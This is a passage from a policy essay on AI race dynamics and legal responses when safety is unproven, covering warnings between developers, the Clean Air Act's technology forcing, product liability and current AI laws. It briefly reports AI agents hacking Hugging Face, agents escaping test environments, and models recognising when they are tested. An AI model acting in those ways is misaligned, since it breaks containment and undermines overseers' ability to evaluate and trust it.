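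But developers choose what to publish, and those who would lose the most if a rival accelerated publish the least. Suppose a rival's acceleration costs an advanced developer $60 million and a less advanced one $20 million. Publishing is worth $30 million to either, before the cost of preparing the report, which is uniformly distributed between zero and $200 million. In equilibrium, advanced developers publish 5 percent of their findings and less advanced ones publish 12 percent. A warning is then equally likely to come from either kind of developer, and the rival accelerates after one in three warnings.

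| Value of publishing | Findings that developers publish | Chance that a warning speeds up the rival | Findings that end in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 7% | 33% | 2.3% |
| $60 million | 14% | 67% | 9.3% |

In the second row, a subsidy of $30 million per report doubles the number of warnings and quadruples the number of times the rival speeds up. The accuracy of the warnings and the share that come from advanced projects do not change, so an official who checked only those would notice nothing wrong.

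In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still make an accident less likely if the developer publishes them only to reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It then publishes only when the benefit of better defences outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A subsidy weakens this safeguard by paying for warnings that do more harm than good, though Ding finds that a limited subsidy can reduce accidents when the developer itself has little to lose from one. Adding a confidential channel to defenders can also make each public warning less likely to prompt a rival to speed up.

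The evidence that warnings have this effect is weak. OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's announcement as "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme that gives selected users access to cybersecurity tools. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published some of the model's test scores, so a rival didn't need to infer its progress from the warning. The evidence that developers react to news of each other's progress in general is stronger. OpenAI says it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

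Ding's result and Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness apply in different situations. Two firms that are already pacing need to see each other's progress to keep trusting each other. When firms have no such understanding, news that one is ahead gives the other a reason to hurry. Developers who want to pace would therefore do better to agree on how they will respond before they share their progress.

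### What developers have done

AI companies have sometimes held back unilaterally. Anthropic placed limits on Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and paused training of its most advanced models. Both companies gave up revenue or time that they could have used against competitors. But these decisions concerned particular models with visible problems. Neither company committed to staying below any general threshold, and each could resume as soon as it was satisfied with its own safeguards.

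Other decisions showed less restraint. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The race models predict this behaviour, although one company's emails can't show how common it is or whether the executives were hurrying because of a rival.

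Promises about resources have a poor record where they could be checked. In the best-known case, OpenAI pledged computing power to a team in 2023, and by Arbel's account most of it never reached that team. The 5 percent for safety research in Gan's scenario is an assumption, so it doesn't show what developers spend. Counts of safety staff or safety papers would be hard to interpret even if every company published them, because they would include work that mainly makes a product easier to sell.

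OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and is close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. If rivals believed this promise, it would remove much of the reason to race at the end, when racing is most dangerous. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified, and a company is unlikely to be generous in judging a rival it has competed with for years.

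Some safety policies let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals don't match them. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic, whose policy contained a similar clause in 2025, reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

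That reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose one careless developer releases a system with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Four others then relax their safeguards, and each adds an independent 2 percent chance. Each of the four can truthfully say that most of the danger came from somebody else, but together they have raised the risk from 10 to 17 percent.

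Such a clause is also a weak threat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain themselves because a renewed race would cost them the profits they earn from pacing. A careless developer loses little when its competitors become careless too, unless it takes the shared hazard seriously, and its own release suggests that it doesn't. A promise to slow down if named rivals also slow down would be more useful. A company would lose almost nothing if the rivals refused, and each rival would have a reason to accept. The companies would still need a way to verify one another's speed, which neither their own policies nor the White House Accord provides.

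## When legislators require safety

The White House Accord leaves AI companies free to change their minds. A law would bind them, but a large expected harm is often not enough to persuade legislators to pass one.

### What makes legislators act

Legislators act most readily when voters can see a harm, connect it to a cause and name a remedy. Los Angeles County, for example, voted quickly for restaurant grades after a television report on dirty kitchens. Viewers knew who ran the kitchens and could easily picture a grade in the window.

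Congress took longer to act on car pollution. Its members had worried about exhaust fumes since the 1950s, but the pressure to act rose sharply after Cleveland's polluted Cuyahoga River caught fire in 1969. Hagerty, a company for car enthusiasts, says that pollution ranked high among voters' issues by the first Earth Day in April 1970, and that President Nixon called the car "our worst polluter of the air". Congress passed a strict law on car exhaust that December. Cars had not caused the fire, so a visible accident can also lead to action on other harms that voters associate with it.

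Organised interests can block a law that most people would benefit from. Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $400 million a year each and save 300 million people $20 a year each. The benefits would be three times the costs, but each firm has enough at stake to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $20. The imbalance is smaller if other firms, such as makers of safety equipment, would profit from the rule. Some people inside the industry may also support the rule. In 1970, the president of the US society of automotive engineers supported regulation because individual buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, according to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*.

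Legislators have little to show for preventing a distant harm. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it has about a 2 percent chance of happening within a two-year term. By the next election, voters will usually have seen the costs of preventing it but no benefit.

Most victims of a worldwide disaster can't vote in any one country's elections. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a legislator who counts only American lives ignores most of the loss. Still, Jones's estimates would justify a lot of spending by a country that counted only its own people. The bigger difficulty is that a national law can't stop a disaster that begins abroad, and opponents can argue that the law will only help foreign competitors.

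When experts disagree, voters have a harder time identifying a cause or a remedy. Opponents of a rule can often justify waiting by pointing to the unresolved dispute, without having to win the argument.

According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the European debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. These incidents may lead to laws on AI agents that escape their test environments, but they are less likely to lead to laws on dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

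### Known and unknown designs

If a safe design exists, legislators can require firms to use it or to meet a level of safety that the design can reach. If nobody has a safe design yet, legislators can still require firms to reach a given level of safety by a certain date.

| | Safe design known | Safe design unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What a law can require | A device, or a level of safety that firms can already reach | A level of safety by a deadline |
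| What inspectors can check | Whether each product complies | At first, only prototypes and predictions |
| What the rule will cost | Roughly known | Unknown |
| Main danger | The standard is too weak, or keeps an old design in use | Nobody complies and the legislators give way |

A weak standard can even make a product less safe, as Laufer and colleagues showed for firms that build on another firm's model. Inspectors can usually detect a missing device, but the emissions tests in New York and Chile show that they may not want to find it.

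A "technology-forcing" law demands a result firms can't yet achieve. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) uses the term only for limits that firms could meet with technology that has worked in experiments or pilot projects but is not ready for wide commercial use. By this definition, legislators are betting that firms can finish a design that already works on a small scale, which is a much smaller gamble than requiring proof that a superhuman AI is safe.

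### The Clean Air Act of 1970

By the late 1950s, the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that burns off leftover hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in a car's exhaust system. Carmakers did not adopt it, and the law gave them little reason to. When a Los Angeles County official wanted to require emission controls, the county's lawyers answered that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market, so carmakers could avoid regulation by not developing one.

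In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The settlement barred them from sharing research on the subject. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, Vinsel finds that this restriction created an "information vacuum" just as regulators needed to know what was technically possible.

Congress then set limits without waiting for a device that could meet them. The 1970 Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90 percent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Edmund Muskie, the bill's chief Senate sponsor, said that protecting public health might mean asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), by the law professor Ann Carlson in Resilience, quotes Ford's warning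 that existing technology "would not permit us to continue to produce cars after January 1, 1975". Only one member of Congress voted against the Act.

Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to delay the 1975 limits by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them and could show that the technology was not available. One senator called this a "realistic escape hatch". Volvo applied for a delay in March 1972, and four other manufacturers soon did the same.

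The evidence was poor. *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the dispute, notes that only one of about 500 test cars had met the limits. None had run for the required 50,000 miles, so the EPA estimated emissions at that distance by multiplying those at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA used a factor of 0.8, which implied that emissions would fall as the cars aged, while the National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.35 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would therefore meet the limit of 0.41 grams by the EPA's method, which gives 0.28, but exceed it by the Academy's, which gives 0.88. The EPA refused the delay in May 1972.

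In February 1973 the court told the EPA to reconsider. Carmakers had to show that they couldn't comply, but if the agency relied on a prediction that contradicted their test results, it had to show that its method was reliable. The court also reasoned that an unnecessary delay would cause little extra pollution, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than older ones, while an impossible deadline could seriously damage an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs.

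The EPA granted the delay that April (U.S. Senate, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). It conservatively estimated that General Motors could meet the original limits on 93 percent of its sales, Ford on 55 percent and Chrysler on none. The industry total was at least 66 percent, which the agency thought too little to satisfy basic demand. The agency also worried that production would break down if every car needed a catalyst at once. It therefore set weaker limits for most of the country and stricter ones for California, which accounted for about a tenth of sales.

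| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| National limit for 1975, after the delay | 1.5 | 15 |
| California limit for 1975, after the delay | 0.9 | 9 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The EPA expected most cars outside California to meet the weaker limits without catalysts, but according to the National Research Council's figures, 81 percent of new cars in the 1975 model year had them. One likely reason is that adjusting the engine instead made cars less pleasant to drive and used more fuel. The wide use of catalysts suggests that the fears about mass production were exaggerated, but it doesn't prove that carmakers could have met the original limits, which were less than a third of the weaker national limits.

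*Milestones*, an EPA chronology, records that in 1977 Congress further postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981, and raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. New cars met the amended limits in 1981. The Act thus achieved most of what it required, about six years late. Carlson gives California much of the credit, because the state kept up the pressure after the national deadline was postponed.

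### The incentive to plead impossibility

Every carmaker told the EPA that catalysts were not ready. The agency wrote that it might have discounted such claims if they had come only from carmakers, which had "an obvious interest in painting a dark picture". It took the claims more seriously because some makers of catalyst parts, which stood to lose sales from a delay, also expected production problems.

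Carmakers had reason to doubt that the government would enforce the deadline. The court thought the EPA would "undoubtedly never" use its power to shut the industry down, and expected the agency to relax the limits to whatever the slowest of the three big companies could achieve. That would put the company that had prepared at a disadvantage, because its cars would cost more and perform worse than its rivals'.

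Suppose a carmaker must spend $100 million to prepare for a deadline. If the government enforces the deadline, the carmaker earns $150 million before that expense if it has prepared and nothing if it hasn't. If the government doesn't enforce it, the carmaker earns $150 million before any expense in both cases. Preparing therefore yields $50 million after the expense whether or not the deadline is enforced, while not preparing yields an expected $150 million times the chance that it isn't. The carmaker prepares only if it thinks enforcement is more than two-thirds likely.

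That chance depends on what the other firms do. A government can close one unprepared firm, but it is unlikely to close a whole industry. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which every firm prepares and one in which none does. Each firm earns $100 million more when none prepares, which gives firms a motive for the kind of conspiracy that the Justice Department alleged.

A fee that the government is sure to collect would work better than a shutdown that nobody expects. In the example, a fee of more than $100 million for each unprepared firm would make preparing the better choice, whatever the others did. A fee that large could still be too low to cover the harm.

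A rival can also show that the target can be met. In a 1977 Senate debate in the Congressional Record, supporters of strict limits pointed to a Volvo on sale in California. Five years earlier, Volvo had been the first company to ask for a delay, but a new type of catalyst let this car beat both the state and federal standards and added only $25 to $50 to its price.

Legislators would find it harder to force the invention of a safe AI design than of a cleaner car. A machine can measure a car's exhaust, but safety tests for AI miss some dangers, and models may recognise when they are being tested. A failed catalyst leaves a car that pollutes more but still drives normally, so California could try the technology first at little risk. Trying an AI design in one state first would not contain the risk if a single failure could do worldwide damage. AI developers also control access to the evidence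 about their own models, so regulators would need independent testers to supply evidence, as the catalyst makers did.

*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) recommends setting ambitious goals and letting firms choose how to reach them, but says that rules encourage innovation only if firms have a credible path to an alternative. This condition is consistent with the earlier search example, in which a ban produced no research if the firm was too pessimistic. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project behind the paper.

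### Product law when no safer design exists

If nobody knows a safer way to build a product, US courts will often find that its design is not defective. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, calls a design defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The victim usually has to show that such a design was available. A narrow exception covers very dangerous products of little value, and some states use other tests, such as whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

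An older rule protects makers of useful products that nobody can make safe. The standard example, from the Institute's previous *Restatement* (1965), is the rabies vaccine, which could have severe side effects but prevented a fatal disease. The maker is not strictly liable if it prepares the vaccine properly and gives adequate warning. Courts have applied this rule mainly to medical products, whose users or doctors can weigh the risks they are warned about against the benefits. The rule is poorly suited to external harm because a warning to the customer doesn't give a bystander any choice.

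The alternative-design test can discourage the search for safer designs. A firm that owes nothing until a safer design exists has as little reason to look for one as the firm without liability in the earlier search example. It may even lose money by finding one. If an unsafe product earned $30 million and did $30 million of harm, while a safe one earned $25 million, discovering the safe design would cost the firm $5 million. The firm would switch to the safe product because it would have to pay for the harm if it kept selling the unsafe one.

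A good argument for the test is that, without it, a jury might condemn a useful product simply because it hurt someone, and firms might withdraw products that do more good than harm. This argument is weaker if a firm can raise its price to cover the harm and still find buyers.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to identify a safer design. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence under certain conditions.

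The EU defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, but not known defects that nobody can fix. A developer that knows its model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice can't use it. A developer that skipped an available test can't use it either, because the defence depends on what someone could have discovered, not on what the firm knew. But the defence gives a developer less reason to invent a better test, since the test might reveal defects that the developer would otherwise not be liable for.

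### The EU directive in December 2026

The new directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Covington (2025), a law firm, explains that it explicitly covers AI and other software, imposes liability regardless of fault and extends compensation to psychological harm. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes how victims also get better access to evidence and how courts can in some cases presume that a product was defective or caused the damage. These presumptions matter for AI because victims can seldom show what went wrong inside a model.

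Financial losses are a large gap in liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

Member states must write the directive into national law, and many were late. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third had published draft bills. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes uneven progress in central and south-eastern Europe and predicts that national procedures will differ. A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. The first informative court rulings will take time, because the rules don't apply to products already on the market.

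The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament now disagree about reviving such rules. One Green member said in support of them, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

### Who should investigate harm

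Product law usually takes effect after an accident, but legislators may want someone to look for the harm earlier. In the published version of their paper, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) ask whether the firm should do this, at the expense of development, or the regulator should do it after release.

Let p be the share of resources that the firm spends on investigation, which is also its chance of finding out how harmful the product is. If its chance of completing the product equals the share left over, the value to society is

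(1 − p)(A + Bp).

A is the value of a finished product whose harm the firm has not determined, allowing for what the regulator may find later. B is the extra value of knowing the harm in advance. The best share of resources for the firm to spend on investigation is (B − A)/(2B), or zero if A is larger than B. With A at $20 million and B at $40 million, that share is a quarter. If a more capable regulator raised A to $40 million, B would fall to $20 million, and the firm should leave all investigation to the regulator.

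The regulator in this model is also biased, because it counts the benefit to consumers but not the firm's profit. Suppose a product is worth $60 million to consumers, earns $40 million for the firm and does $80 million of harm. Society gains $20 million from it, but the regulator sees a loss of $20 million and bans it. A fine of at least $20 million would lead the regulator to allow the product, because it counts the fine as a gain for consumers.

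If the regulator can't determine the harm, it can't impose a fine. Figueroa and colleagues therefore recommend giving it different powers depending on the harm everyone expects in advance.

| Expected harm | Fines for known harm | Ban without proof of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Below the benefit to consumers | Any level | Makes no difference |
| Above that, but below the total benefit including profit | High enough to prevent needless bans | Forbidden |
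| Above the total benefit | The firm's whole profit | Allowed |

Such powers remove the firm's own reason to investigate, so a legislator who wants the firm to investigate has to accept some bad decisions by the regulator. In the paper's calculations, where the product is worth 1 to consumers and 1 to the firm, accepting those decisions is not worthwhile if the expected harm is 1.49 or less. It becomes worthwhile when the expected harm is 1.65 or more, and the mix of bans and leniency described earlier then works best.

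Competition reduces how much each firm investigates potential harm. In one calculation, a firm without rivals devotes 47.5 percent of its resources to investigation. Two firms competing for the whole market devote nothing if effort largely determines who wins. If luck matters much more, each devotes 31 percent, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is 52 percent, higher than with a single firm. A close AI race in which small leads matter would resemble the case where neither firm investigates, and Figueroa and colleagues conclude that regulators then have to do most of the investigating.

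They suggest that regulators should take the lead in investigating harm in industries such as aerospace, where they can evaluate it fairly easily, and that firms should take the lead on digital platforms. For gene editing, where investigation is costly for both, they suggest sharing the work. The same probably applies to advanced AI. But the model assumes that a product does no harm while the regulator investigates it, and that firms can't hide what they find. Neither assumption is reliable for AI, which strengthens the case for testing before release and for protecting employees who report dangers.

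### What AI laws require when safety is unproven

Current AI laws mostly require developers to assess and report risks. They seldom require proof that a model is safe.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | If the developer can't show that its model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with wider enforcement since August 2026 | It must assess and reduce the risk, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
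| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | It may release the model if it publishes the required information |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress in September 2026 | It may not build a superintelligent system at all |

The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing more of the AI Act's rules on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test their models, protect them from theft, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers who sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria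 they set themselves.

The EU approach has the advantage of letting a regulator step in before anyone is harmed. But regulators will find it hard to overrule a developer's judgement when nobody can measure the risk well. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover the kind of incident that Jahangir describes. Meyers and de Streel report a different criticism, that the Act disproportionately hinders European AI companies.

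California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

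Disclosure is a reasonable first step when legislators don't know what to require. It gives them evidence for later rules, and incident reports can reveal a harm before it becomes a disaster. But a developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the companies with the main duties, so it would hardly affect when they decide to release.

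The New York legislature originally went further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. The original rule could have stopped a dangerous release, but developers would have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable, because there was no accepted safe design to compare a model with.

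Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the federal ban. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, the magazine Reason reported in November 2026. Reason objects that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. A ban offers the most protection if no safe design exists, provided other countries adopt bans too. It encourages firms to look for a safe design only if they expect legislators to lift the ban once somebody finds one.

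The history of the Clean Air Act suggests that firms are more likely to believe a threat to ban a product if it is made before people depend on the product. Before a superintelligent product exists, no jobs or customers depend on it, so a government can credibly threaten to keep it off the market. Once millions of people relied on it, legislators would face the same pressure to give way as they did with cars.
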